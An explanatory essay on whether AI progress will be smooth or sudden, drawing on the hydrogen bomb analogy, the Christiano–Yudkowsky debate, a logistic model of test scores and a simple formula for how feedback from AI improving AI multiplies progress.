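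*Notes on Dark Sun*, a commentary on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, argues that the years after 1945 resemble today's AI more than the Manhattan Project does. Physicists had already created a powerful technology and were scaling it up, while a rival was close behind, secrets were leaking and computing power was short. Energy per kilogram rose very fast, but without another large discontinuity. This comparison suggests that AI will progress steeply, but not necessarily with a sudden break.

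### Smooth and sudden progress in AI

AI progress also looks smooth or sudden depending on the measure. In the 2021 conversation with Christiano, Yudkowsky compared the language model GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of road situations and is still worth almost nothing economically. The share of situations such a car can handle might rise steadily for years, while its earnings might stay at zero for most of that time and then jump once it can manage the last percent. Christiano thought GPT-3's bigger problem was that it was still "really dumb", and expected gradual improvement on measures such as how long an AI system takes to do a task and how good the result is.

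A steep rise in a test score is also compatible with steady progress underneath. Suppose that all the tasks in a test are equally hard, and that a model with ability a solves a task of difficulty d with probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a-d)}}$$

If ability rises at a constant rate and a test score goes from 1 to 70 percent in eight months, the score is only about 13 percent after four months, so most of the gain comes in the second half. Real tests mix easier and harder tasks, which flattens the curve, but when tasks are close in difficulty, steady progress can look like a jump.

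Christiano and Yudkowsky disagreed in much the same way about AI that improves AI. Christiano saw improving AI without human help as one more task, and expected AI to get continuously better at it. Yudkowsky thought that once AI reached a high enough level, progress would become extremely fast, as it did when early hominids gave way to humans.

Later writers still disagree about this kind of feedback. AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, expects a loop of recursive self-improvement to begin within two to ten years and calls this the biggest disagreement between the two sides. AI Snake Oil accepts that such a loop is possible but expects bottlenecks, such as the cost of computing and the need to collect real-world data, to hold it back.

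The arithmetic of the pile shows why we can't predict much from a modest amount of feedback. If each improvement leads on average to k further improvements, feedback multiplies the total by 1/(1 − k). Raising k from 0 to 0.5 doubles the total, and raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 multiplies the total by another five, even though both values are below the threshold of 1. A single estimate of how much AI speeds up AI research couldn't show whether k is rising, or how fast.
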